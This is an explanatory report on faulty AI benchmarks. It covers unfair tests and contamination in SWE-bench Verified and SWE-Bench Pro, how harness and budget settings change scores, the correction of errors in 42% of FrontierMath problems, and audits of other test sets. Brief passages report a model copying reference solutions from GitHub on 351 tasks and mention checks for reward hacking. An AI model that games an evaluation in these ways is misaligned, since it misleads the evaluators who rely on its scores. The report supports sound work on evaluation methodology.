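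OpenAI chose these 138 tasks because a strong model often failed them, not at random. Unfair tests should be most common among such tasks, so the 59.4% is not a direct estimate for the other 362. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, which is a minimum if the reviewers were right, because they did not examine the rest. The sample was also poorly suited to finding weak tests, which let incorrect solutions pass. In its introduction to the interview, Latent Space restated the finding as more than 60% of "remaining problems" being unsolvable, which is a higher figure and a broader claim than OpenAI had reported.

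Aggarwal and Hu later examined all 500 tasks. They gave two language models the description and tests for each task, asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass, and flagged the task as unfair only if both models answered no. On tasks already known to be fair or unfair, this method flagged 89% of the unfair ones and 4% of the fair ones. It flagged 117 of the Verified tasks, or 23%. The top 30 submissions solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average, against 88% of the others.

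To check whether the flagged tests were at fault, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen them, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed. Of these, 61% passed, which would raise some agents' scores by as much as 12 percentage points. Some of the passing patches are probably wrong, because loosening a test can also let bad code through. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. The difference between 61% and 29% is good evidence that many of the flagged tests had rejected correct work.

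### Evidence that models had seen the answers

OpenAI also dropped the benchmark because of contamination. It had warned of this risk when it released Verified in 2024, since the bugs and their fixes were on the public internet. By 2026 its model GPT-5.2 was solving 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve fairly. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a setting named "edit_only", which the task description doesn't specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a setting of that name around version 4.1.

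Solving an unfair task doesn't alone prove that a model remembers the answer. Nearly every leading agent solved four of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged, and the researchers suggest that agents generally make the choices the tests expect. The recollection in GPT-5.2's reasoning is stronger evidence, and so is an experiment in which OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task and its fix when given only the task's ID number. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix from a short piece of the task description. GPT-5 could see the answers and might have leaked them, so OpenAI had another model check the strong cases for leaks.

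This evidence shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much that raised their scores, because OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model could reproduce. Contamination also partly hid the unfair tests, since a model that remembers the name "get_annotation" can pass a test that a better programmer who hadn't seen it would fail.

The benchmark's creators didn't accept that public data makes it invalid. Ofir Press (2026), one of them, argued that scores would not have started near 0% if models simply memorized answers. This is a fair argument that training on public code isn't enough to do well. It is less convincing about newer models, which developers trained after the benchmark became famous, and it doesn't explain the fixes that those models reproduced. According to Latent Space, the creators put the highest achievable score at between 87% and 95%. OpenAI's audit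 implies at most about 84% for a model that neither remembers nor guesses what the unfair tests require.

In June 2026, SWE-bench's website still described Verified as a subset "for reliable evaluation". Epoch AI kept running the benchmark but labelled it "Flawed", with an estimated error rate of 5–10%.

### The recommended successor

OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. OpenAI had found much less contamination in it but did not report a comparable audit of its tests. The next day, a blogger who had audited 100 random tasks from SWE-Bench Pro wrote that it was much worse than Verified and asked people not to switch. The most common fault was tests that barely checked the requested feature. In one task, the tests required an operator meaning "is not one of" to behave like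 "is one of", because the project's developers had made that mistake and corrected it later.

OpenAI's own audit came in July. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* says an automated filter flagged 286 tasks, which investigator agents and human engineers then reviewed. The agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken, and the engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken. The Decoder describes one task whose instructions asked for one space while the hidden test expected two. OpenAI explicitly retracted its recommendation five months after making it.

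Some of the old faults had come back too. Dan and colleagues, at Scale AI and Reflection AI, report that SWE-Bench Pro's test environments had contained later commits with the fixes. Models could also get the answers through open network access. One leading model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed. With GitHub blocked, it passed only 237 of those tasks.

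For version 2, released in October 2026, they repaired 391 tasks and dropped 89, together 66% of the original set. That isn't the share of tasks that had been unfair, because for 223 of the repaired tasks the only task-specific change was to the grading files, and another 15 got new wording that fixed no defect. Where the instructions left something out, engineers added it and kept the hidden tests as they were. A second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the answer then had to solve the edited task from the instructions alone. This is a better check than asking reviewers whether a task looks fair, as the screening for Verified had done, but it takes more work. In total, 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the review.

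The best agent solves 99.4% of the repaired tasks, so the benchmark can no longer separate the leading models. Many of the faults became visible only with stronger models. Olivia Watkins, one of the OpenAI researchers in the Latent Space interview, said it is much easier to find a fault by looking at a very capable agent's best attempt than in the abstract. In version 2, running strong agents on every task and studying their failures turned up 39 suspect tasks that a comparison of instructions and tests had missed. If this is typical, evaluators should expect to audit a benchmark again as scores rise.

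### Old scores under an unchanged name

None of these repairs changed the scores that developers had already published. Since 2024, the name "SWE-bench Verified" has covered several slightly different tests. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks, and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, because the rest would not run reliably on their machines. Epoch AI uses 484. The maintainers have also fixed faulty environments over time, including those that let agents see a repository's later history. A score from early 2025 and one from 2026 can therefore have the same name even though only the earlier agent could look up the answer in that history.

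The missing tasks have little effect on scores. Epoch AI calculates that excluding the 16 tasks it omits would change GPT-5 Mini's score on the public leaderboard by 0.1 percentage points. Its February 2026 upgrade of the harness, environments and token limits had a much larger effect, raising scores significantly. Epoch gave the upgraded test a new version number, 2.0.0, re-ran the main models, and took older results off the default graph. In a dated log, it notes which later changes should not affect scores. Someone who copied a figure from Epoch in 2025 can at least find out that it is no longer comparable with newer ones, which is harder with a figure from a developer's launch announcement.

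One advantage of SWE-bench is that many teams on its leaderboard published the patches their agents wrote. This let Yu and colleagues, and later Aggarwal and Hu, regrade old work without running any agent again. But a patch alone doesn't show whether the agent worked out the fix, remembered it from training or read it in the project's history. The transcript may show that an agent looked up the answer, but a remembered answer may leave no trace.

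## One model, different scores: harness settings and reproducibility

A model's scores on a benchmark can differ even when the tasks are identical, because each evaluator chooses its own harness, budget and way of accessing the model. An early example involves FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI developed with funding from OpenAI. On January 31, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that its new model o3-mini solved over 32% of them. Epoch AI then tested the model itself and measured 11%.

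| | OpenAI | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Python | Python |
| Attempts | First attempt only | One submitted answer |
| Harness | Not described | Its own, with a published prompt |
| Compute | Not stated | Limited, apparently to 100,000 tokens per problem |
| Problems | 180, from a November 2024 version | 290, from a February 2025 version |

OpenAI called its figures provisional and noted that the chart beside them showed scores without tools. It did not explain how it got the higher score. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three possible reasons for the gap: a more powerful internal harness, more computation during the test, or the different set of problems. Epoch AI was not involved in OpenAI's runs, so it could not determine which reason was right.

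The set of problems is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Solving 32% of 180 problems means solving about 58. If Epoch's full set still contained those 180 problems and the model failed all the others, it would have solved at least 48 of Epoch's 290, or 17%. That minimum assumes that the ten problems Epoch had set aside as public examples were all among the 58. The remaining possible explanations are the harness and the compute. In November 2025, Epoch raised its token limit tenfold, to 1,000,000 per problem, because models were reaching the old limit more often. The old limit could explain part of the gap if OpenAI had let o3-mini reason for longer, but outsiders couldn't test this without OpenAI's settings. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* addressed errors in 42% of the problems in 2026, so both scores also included some faulty problems.

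A similar gap appeared in April 2025 with the larger model o3. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* recounts that OpenAI had claimed more than 25% in December and Epoch AI measured less. This time OpenAI gave a specific reason. Wenda Zhou, a member of its technical staff, said the company had optimized the released model for speed and cost since the December demonstration, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised*. The name "o3" had therefore referred to two different models.

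Such large gaps are not typical of simple tests. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test, most developers' scores are close to Epoch AI's. Scores can differ more on agentic tests. When OpenAI announced o3-mini, it reported two scores for the model on SWE-bench Verified: 39% with an open-source harness called Agentless and 61% with an internal harness designed to get the most out of the model.

### The settings and their effects

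To make a result repeatable, an evaluator has to record the exact model version and provider, reasoning setting, prompts, tools, token and time limits, retries, handling of long contexts, and versions of the grader and tasks. Researchers have measured the effects of many of these.

Evaluators often reach a model through a hosting company, and the choice of company can affect the score. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, report that the host Together AI switched to a newer version of DeepSeek R1 on the day it came out, under the same name. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many hosts, could by default send one request to a copy of a model stored at 4-bit precision and the next to an 8-bit copy. Epoch AI found that OpenRouter's requests to Amazon's hosting service dropped the reasoning setting for the open model GPT-OSS, so "low", "medium" and "high"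 all performed the same. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-percentage-point difference on τ-bench between its own programming interface and the standard one, though it has an interest in recommending its own.

Reasoning settings are hard to compare even when they work. The software library that Kapoor and colleagues used turned "high" into 4,096 reasoning tokens for Anthropic's models, while OpenAI doesn't publish what its own "high" means. In 21 of their 36 comparisons, a higher setting left accuracy the same or lower. They ran most tests only once, so chance may explain some of those results.

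Prompts now have little effect on scores in simple tests. Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures (a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words) with GPT-OSS on GPQA Diamond. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, about as much as they varied between runs with the same settings. But a model can still lose points if its answers aren't in the format the grader expects. Epoch AI recorded a score of 15% for an older model, Yi-34B-Chat, on these four-option questions, where guessing would give 25%, because the grader gave no credit for answers in the wrong format.

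To measure the effect of the harness, *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran the same models and tasks in seven harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. The 300 tasks resemble office and software work, such as collecting documents from participants and reminding those who haven't sent theirs. For each task, every combination of model and harness started with the same files and had a limit of 150 turns. Programs checked each part of the finished work and gave partial credit, or zero if the agent had broken a safety rule.

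On the 274 tasks that all ten models attempted, nine of the models scored 5.0 to 9.5 points higher in their best harness than in their worst. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, a gap of 39.2 points. This was partly because Qwen kept calling a file-reading tool that Goose doesn't have, while other models used the command line instead. A gap this large can reverse a comparison between models. Qwen beat Gemma-4-31B by 5.8 points in OpenCode and lost to it by 26.8 in Goose.

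The size of the effect also depends on what counts as success. GLM-5.3's average scores in OpenCode and Codex were less than two points apart, but it fully completed 35.8% of the tasks in OpenCode and only 22.3% in Codex. Yao and colleagues ran each combination once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Token limits can matter as much as the harness. In the AISI hacking tests, a tenfold larger token budget improved performance by up to 59%. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study by AISI and Irregular, had already concluded that hacking tests of recent models need large budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, extends the work to other subjects. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25%, but on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model's performance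 levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

A token limit can also distort estimates of progress, because longer tasks need more tokens and reach the limit first. AISI estimates that the best models have an 80% chance of completing hacking tasks that take a person about two hours when given 2.5 million tokens per task, and the same chance on 14-hour tasks when given 50 million. Newer models also gain more from a higher limit, so the trend over the past year's models is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

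What a score measures depends on how many attempts the model gets. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then about 0.72 after recalculating the score to allow several attempts, according to Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*. The lower score measures how reliably the model succeeds, and the higher one is closer to measuring whether it can succeed at all. AISI's experiments in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) allow many more attempts, with up to 999 submissions in one run. A second model ends the run if three submissions in a row are essentially the same. Scores from this set-up are not comparable with first-attempt scores.

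Evaluators also have to decide how often to retry a request that fails for technical reasons. When Epoch AI tested Grok 4 on FrontierMath's 48 hardest problems in July 2025, it was in a hurry and did not retry failed requests. The model solved one problem, a score of 2%, and connection errors affected eight others. If it had also solved those eight, it would have scored 19%. Epoch published the number of errors beside the score, so readers can work this out.

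During a long run, the record can outgrow the amount of text the model can take in. Many harnesses handle this with compaction, which replaces older material with a summary. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 does better on long hacking tests with compaction than without it. But Yao and colleagues found that in 38 of 237 runs of DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the harness Nanobot, compaction removed the results of tool calls before the model had seen them. In one of these runs, the model kept re-reading small parts of the source code and wrote nothing until its 46th request. Evaluators therefore need to record the compaction method and the point at which it starts, not just that compaction was on.

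### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor and colleagues wanted to reduce these differences by running many benchmarks on shared software. They lead the Princeton team whose leaderboard carries the warnings about τ-bench. Only two of their nine benchmarks had ever been run with the same harness on four or more of their nine models, so most published scores were hard to compare.

Their software runs the tasks in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines, which cut the time for an evaluation from weeks to hours. It records every call to a model along with its cost. An agent's own prompts and tools connect to it through a small standard interface. The team made 21,730 runs for about $40,000 and published the transcripts.

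Kapoor and colleagues then used Docent, a tool in which a language model searches transcripts for behaviour that the user describes. Their most serious discovery was that test tasks had leaked into the worked examples for an agent that came with the official τ-bench benchmark. They had already spent about $1,000 on runs with this agent, and they threw out all of its results. They argue that they would never have caught the leak from scores alone. A simple text comparison between the example file and the test tasks would also have revealed it, before they spent the money. Their paper dates from October 2025, but they didn't remove the results from the leaderboard until December, so visitors may have kept seeing the invalid scores for some weeks.

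The review also found many obstacles that had little to do with agents' ability, such as crashing browsers, missing files and software that wouldn't install. Agents met at least one in roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks. On AssistantBench, a test of web research, they did so in 56% of failed tasks and 2% of successful ones. That contrast suggests the obstacles caused many of the failures, but Kapoor and colleagues point out that an agent might still have failed for another reason without the obstacle. Agents also got conflicting instructions on AssistantBench. The benchmark's instructions were to return a blank if they couldn't find an answer, while the harness's were to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models returned an explanation of why they had no answer, which the grader counted as wrong.

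People checked samples of Docent's flags and agreed with 87% to 100% of them, depending on the benchmark. They did not measure how much Docent had missed. Shared software also has a drawback, since one fault in it can affect every model's score.

### How inspect_evals checks a benchmark

Evaluators often rewrite published benchmarks to run on their own systems, which can introduce new faults. The repository inspect_evals collects more than 70 such rewrites for Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software. AISI created the repository with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes the process for adding a benchmark.

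Much of the work comes from groups of volunteers in a five-week programme. They write a plan covering what the benchmark tests, how it scores answers and how they will verify the code. A project manager and another volunteer review the plan. The volunteers then work in pairs and run each other's code on part of the data. Automated tests check that the basic functions work, including any custom tools and graders. Reviewers read logs to confirm that a leading model or a person can complete the tasks, and to catch broken tools and possible reward hacking. Contributors outside the programme follow a written guide, but their code goes through the same automated tests and log review.

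The last step is to run a leading model and compare its score with the published one. Contributors have to investigate any difference of more than 5%. Differences this large are fairly common, because the original authors tend to leave out details such as the temperature.

The comparison is less strict than it sounds. To save money, contributors often test only 10–20% of the data or stop at $100. If a model's true score is 70% and they test 100 questions, chance alone would put the result more than five points off nearly a quarter of the time, even with perfect code and a correct published score. A fault that lowers the score by three points would be easy to miss. A close match can also mean that the new version has copied the old one's faults. Abbas and colleagues warn that errors in a popular repository could spread through the research community.

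Repeating questions helps only up to a point. Abbas and colleagues use a rule from Evan Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, to decide how many repeats to run. Let W be the average variance in a model's score when it answers the same question again, B the variance between questions, and K the number of times each question is run. More repeats add little once W/K is much smaller than B. For example, if W is 0.08 and B is 0.12, W/K + B is 0.20 with one run per question and 0.14 with four. No number of repeats can bring the total below 0.12, so making the score more precise beyond that point requires more questions.

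### OpenAI's guidance for outside evaluators

OpenAI published its advice on harnesses on May 29, 2026. It recommends that evaluators start from the claim they want to make.

| Claim | Harness | Evidence to report |
|---|---|---|
| A system can do a certain kind of task | The strongest set-up that a capable user would reasonably use | Tools, budget and cost, and why the set-up is a fair stand-in for real use |
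| One system outperforms another | The same harness, or a fixed set chosen in advance, with the same tasks, scoring and budget | The shared set-up, its cost and its known limitations |
| Safeguards withstand an attack | The strongest credible attack for the kind of attacker in question | The safeguards, the method of attack and the attacker's budget |

OpenAI also wants every report to describe the tasks, the model and its reasoning setting, and the limits on turns, tokens, time and attempts. The report should explain how the evaluator checked for problems such as reward hacking, refusals and contamination, and how confirmed cases affected the score. Where possible, it should give the expected cost of each success, because a low success rate can still matter if an attacker can afford to keep trying. The list omits the versions of the tasks and the grader, which an evaluator also needs to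 report. OpenAI's o3-mini announcement would not have met this standard, since it gave neither the harness nor the budget behind the 32%.

OpenAI wrote this advice about tests of its own products, and some of it concerns Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI reasonably asks evaluators who measure what its models can do to include at least a baseline run in Codex, because customers are likely to use the models that way. It also suggests Codex as a shared harness for comparing different companies' models, which could favour OpenAI's models if they work unusually well in it. Yao and colleagues' results on the 274 general tasks show no such advantage. Among the seven harnesses, Codex came fifth or sixth in average score for each of the three GPT-5.6 models, and it came first only for two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The differences are small, but they suggest that OpenAI's models can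 do better than a Codex run shows, which is consistent with OpenAI's advice to treat that run as a minimum.

The evaluator Epoch AI also recommends comparing models with a standard harness and using leading products to find out what the best systems can do, but it is more wary than OpenAI of tailoring the harness to each model. OpenAI considers a custom harness for every task and system ideal but impractical, whereas Epoch warns that evaluators may raise the score on one test without drawing out any broader ability. Abbas and colleagues avoid the problem by adding no special prompts or harnesses, but admit that this may still favour some models.

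In Harness-Bench, Yao and colleagues used some of the tasks to pick the best of seven harnesses for each model, then tested those choices on the rest. Compared with using one harness for all the models, choosing one for each model changed average scores by at most 0.14 points and raised the share of fully completed tasks by 2.5 to 2.7 points. One good harness therefore seems to be enough for comparing average scores. The experiment only covered existing harnesses, so a custom-built one might still make a larger difference.

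AISI asks for more than OpenAI does. It wants evaluators to test at several budgets and report a curve, so readers can see whether performance was still rising when the test stopped. A curve is more informative than a single score with a note about the budget, but the largest runs are expensive. AISI is working on ways to predict the results of those runs from cheaper ones.

Developers need this advice for their own tests as well. Stein-Perlman points out that Anthropic scored one of its Claude models at 0.21 on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, where METR had scored the same model at 0.51. Anthropic had said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's but did not explain why. Anyone who relied on the lower score to judge whether the model was dangerous would have underestimated its abilities.

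### Four checks before a full run

These practices can be combined into a short routine for evaluators to follow before testing a new model or after changing their software.

A known-solution run checks that the grader passes the reference solution to every task. When Yao and colleagues tried this on Harness-Bench, all 300 passed. A failure can reveal a missing file, a changed website or a grader that rejects its own answer key. The solution has to run in the same environment the model will use, or the check will miss problems such as a memory limit that is too low. The check can't detect wrong answer keys, like those in τ-bench, or tests that reject other correct solutions, like those in SWE-bench.

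An evaluator can check the grader by running an agent that does nothing. The agent should fail every task except those where changing nothing is correct, such as τ-bench's refusals. If it passes any other task, the grader may be accepting an untouched environment, files may be left over from an earlier run, or the software may be counting a crash as a success. The evaluator can also simulate a rate-limit error in the same run to see what the software records. Kapoor and colleagues found that some agents failed silently after such errors, and the software then marked the answers wrong.

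The third run uses a reference model whose score on the same version of the test is already known. It can detect cut-off replies, a lost reasoning setting or a prompt that leads to answers in the wrong format, which the first two runs miss because they don't involve a language model. Anthropic discovered its problem with memory limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0 partly because its scores didn't match the official leaderboard. Before using the host Fireworks to run DeepSeek-V3.2 on FrontierMath, Epoch AI checked that the model did as well on public benchmarks through Fireworks as through DeepSeek's own service. The scores matched, but Fireworks produced so many errors that Epoch tested only 100 randomly chosen problems from the main set and retried each until it finished.

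The reference model should score somewhere in the middle, because faults are harder to detect when a model passes nearly everything or nothing. The evaluator should also set the acceptable range in advance. With 100 tasks and an expected score of 60%, chance can move the result by ten points in either direction. A match on so few tasks rules out a large fault but not a small one, so someone still has to read some transcripts.

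**A recorded configuration file.** The evaluator saves the settings in a file and publishes it with the score. Here is an invented example:

```yaml
model: example-model-2026-09-14   # dated version
provider: developer's own service
interface: responses-api
reasoning: high
temperature: 1.0
harness: example-agent 2.3.1
prompt: repair-prompt-v4.txt
tools: [shell, file-editor]
network: blocked
memory: 8 GB
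token_limit: 10000000             # input and output
time_limit: 8 hours
attempts: 1
retries_after_errors: 10          # then report separately
context: summarize at 130000 tokens
tasks: accounting-repair 1.4.0
grader: accounting-grader 1.4.2
code_revision: 7c1e0ab
```

The file should contain what the software actually did, because a host can ignore a setting, as happened with GPT-OSS. The evaluator can compare the reasoning setting with the number of reasoning tokens in the logs, and try to reach an outside address to confirm that the network is blocked. The code revision identifies the exact version of the testing software. Epoch AI already publishes task code identical or very close to what it ran, and plans to add the revision for each run.

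If two evaluators get different scores, they can compare their harness settings files line by line, then re-run the test, removing one difference at a time. A developer that wants to keep its best harness secret can still run its model with the outside evaluator's settings file and publish that score next to the one from its own harness.

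## FrontierMath: errors found in 42% of problems

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, the benchmark behind the two o3-mini scores, in November 2024 with the help of more than 60 mathematicians, according to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), the consultancy Digital Applied's account of the later correction. By mid-2025 the benchmark had 350 problems. The 300 in Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level. The 50 in Tier 4 are research problems that each took a professor or postdoc several weeks to develop. A specialist needs several hours to solve a typical problem and days for the hardest.

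The model submits a short function that returns its answer, and a program compares that answer with the key. Grading is therefore quick, but the program doesn't check the reasoning, so a correct solution is marked wrong if the key is off by even one. Most answers are large numbers or complicated expressions, so a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right.

### From 7% to 42%

Expert mathematicians vetted the problems, and when reviewers rechecked some of them, about 1 in 20 needed correcting. Epoch estimated at release that 7% of the problems had errors, counting fatal ambiguities in the question and faults in the answer key or the checking program.

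Epoch AI relied on a similar figure in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025). It counted 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 (57%) that at least one model had solved, and guessed that unlimited attempts would raise this share to at most 70%. It knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems but allowed for 10%, which left about 20% that were too hard for the models of the time.

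The later audit found errors in 43% of the problems in these tiers, leaving 57% without known errors, the same share that models had solved. The match is probably partly coincidence, since some sound problems must have been too hard for the models and some faulty ones solvable. But it suggests that many of the problems that looked too hard had incorrect answer keys.

In January 2026, a strong run by GPT-5.2 Pro exposed errors in two Tier 4 problems, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. One problem had a faulty grader, so Epoch AI regraded old answers and gave credit to GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2. In the other, the question itself was wrong, so regrading old answers wouldn't help. Epoch AI instead ran the corrected problem on every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4, and two models solved it.

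On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were right and promised new scores after a thorough human review. It released version 2 on June 12 and listed the totals in the changelog of *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

| | Version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Corrected or removed | Version 2 |
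|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 128 (43%) | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 19 (38%) | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 147 (42%) | 338 |

AI flagged about a third of the 350 problems, or about 117. The final count was higher, although one might expect human reviewers to dismiss some of the flags. Epoch removed 14% of the Tier 4 problems but less than 2% of the others, perhaps because research problems are harder to fix.

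### How the scores moved

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board after the corrections and rankings stayed similar. On version 1, GPT-5.4 Pro had set records of 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. On version 2, Claude Fable 5 took the lead with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Because these are different models, the comparison mixes real progress with the effect of the corrections.

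Separating the two requires the same model's score on both versions. Digital Applied, drawing partly on a secondary leaderboard, gives GPT-5.5 about 35% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the new one, and attributes most of the rise to the corrections. That is barely possible. A score of 35% on the 48 private problems means the model solved 17. If the seven removed problems were all private ones that GPT-5.5 had failed, its score would rise to 17 of 41, or 41%. If it then solved all 12 corrected problems, it would reach 29 of 41, or 71%. It probably didn't solve every one, so luck or a change of settings may explain some of the rise.

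The gaps between systems can also change a lot even when the rankings stay similar. Google's "AI co-mathematician" led GPT-5.5 by about 13 points on the old Tier 4, where it scored 48%, but by only three points on the new one, where it scored 75.6%. Its older run did not have the compute limits that applied to the other models, so not all of that change comes from the corrections.

### Why wrong keys cost strong models most

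Suppose a model can solve a share *p* of the problems, and a share *e*, spread evenly, have wrong answer keys. Correct answers to those problems are marked wrong, and wrong answers almost never match the wrong keys. The model's measured score is therefore *p*(1 − *e*), which is *p* × *e* lower than the share it can solve.

If 40% of the answer keys are wrong, a model that can solve 90% of the problems scores 54%, a loss of 36 points. A model that can solve 10% scores 6% and loses only 4 points, because it would have failed most of the faulty problems anyway. The stronger model still ranks higher, but its lead shrinks from 80 points to 48. No model can score above 60%, so progress seems to stall near that score even if models keep improving.

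This fits what Epoch reported, but the 42% includes ambiguous questions, some of which a model could still have answered as the author intended, so it does not measure *e* directly. Errors may also be more common in some kinds of problems than in others, in which case they can change how the models rank.

### Why reviewers missed the errors

*FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, a newsletter commentary, describes many of the errors as slips such as a lost minus sign, a count off by one, or a correct result copied wrongly into the checking code. This is not an official tally, but it fits Epoch's phrase "small but critical errors".

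Slips like these are easy to miss when reading someone else's solution, because each step looks plausible. Engineers avoided this on SWE-Bench Pro by solving each edited task without seeing the answer, but solving a FrontierMath problem takes hours or days. At one day per problem, a specialist would need well over a year to check all 350, and no specialist knows every field involved. A reviewer who reads only the mathematics also won't notice a mistake in the code.

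A second reviewer who reads the same solution is likely to miss the same errors. The figure of 1 in 20 therefore included only errors that a second reading could find, and the actual error rate may have been much higher.

A model can attempt every problem from scratch many times at little cost. When the answers are large numbers, several attempts are very unlikely to agree by chance. If they agree on an answer that differs from the key, either the attempts share a mistake or the key is wrong, and a mathematician can compare the two solutions to find where they differ. For example, several models had answered 281718171540 to one of FrontierMath's public problems, which was correct for the question as printed. The question contained an error, which Epoch fixed in January 2026.

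This check only works if the models can solve the problems. When FrontierMath came out, all six models that Epoch tested solved fewer than 2%, so their wrong answers were little evidence of errors in the answer key. By 2026, GPT-5.5 had reportedly helped find many of the errors. But Epoch could have started earlier. By October 2025 it had the results of 127 runs on Tiers 1–3, which it could have searched with little effort for answers that recurred but didn't match the key.

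### Three other searches for faulty questions

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many subjects. In 2025 the research organization FutureHouse judged about 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers wrong or misleading. Experts had spent only a few minutes on each question when the exam was made, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

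*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) then reviewed the whole exam. Outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation, while several models attempted each question eight times as a cross-check. The team at the Chinese company Alibaba passed 668 questions unchanged. Two groups of experts independently proposed corrections to the questions that looked repairable, and a third group decided between them, producing 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 stayed in a separate "uncertain" set, with a note on the expertise needed to settle each one.

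Not all of the 1,143 revisions corrected a wrong answer. Some changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect scores, and others are debatable. One question concerned speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it. The task was to give the acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The key's answer was "less than 1", because of tiny numerical differences between computer operations. The team changed it to exactly 1, which is correct in theory, but the question's author may have been asking about the practical effect.

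The seven models in the results table gained 7.8 to 11.5 percentage points on the full exam. Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest, gained the least, rising from 40.4% to 48.2%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 gained the most, rising from 24.9% to 36.4%. Under the simple formula above, the strongest model would have gained the most. On the questions with a corrected wording or answer, Gemini rose from 19% to 49% and DeepSeek from 8% to 47%. Gemini may have been better at guessing what a faulty question was meant to ask, or it may have seen the wrong answers in training. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) raises the second possibility for models that match wrong answer keys on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

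Sanmi Koyejo and Sang Truong at Stanford University used the pattern of right and wrong answers across many models to decide which questions people should check. Their statistics come from educational testing theory, in which test-takers who do well overall should be more likely to get each question right. A question is suspicious if strong models fail it while weak ones pass, or if unusually many models fail it. A language model then examines the flagged questions and explains what might be wrong before a person decides.

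Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) describes a method for flagging faulty benchmark questions. Across nine benchmarks, 84% of the questions it flagged had real flaws. One grader, for example, rejected "$5.00" because the key had "$5". In one case, correcting the questions moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place. The 84% measures precision, so it doesn't show how many faulty questions the method missed. The method can also do little with a question that every model fails, because it has no difference between strong and weak models to examine. In 2024, every model failed many of the FrontierMath problems.

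On December 1, 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder released a preprint on MMLU, a simpler test. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and found 69 on which all 12 gave the same answer and it differed from the key. They could settle 63 of these, and the key was wrong in all 63. The models' answer was right in 61. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and on the other, experts chose an option that neither the models nor the key had given.

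One disputed question asked how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and GDP. The answer key listed both as falling. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct because the purchase raises consumer spending by the same amount that it lowers net exports.

Unanimity among the models still missed most of the known errors. MMLU-Redux, an earlier expert review, had corrected 85 keys among these questions, and all 12 models agreed against the old key on only 34 of them (40%). Of the 63 wrong keys, 29 were new. If unanimity also catches 40% of the errors in questions that MMLU-Redux had not covered, those questions contain roughly 70 wrong keys.

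| Search | Sample | What leads to a flag | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 350 problems | AI-assisted review, followed by human review | 135 corrected, 12 removed |
| Zhai and colleagues | 2,500 questions | Expert review, with models' answers as a cross-check | 668 passed, 1,143 revised, 689 uncertain |
| Koyejo and Truong | Nine benchmarks | An unusual pattern of right and wrong answers across models | 84% of flagged questions were faulty |
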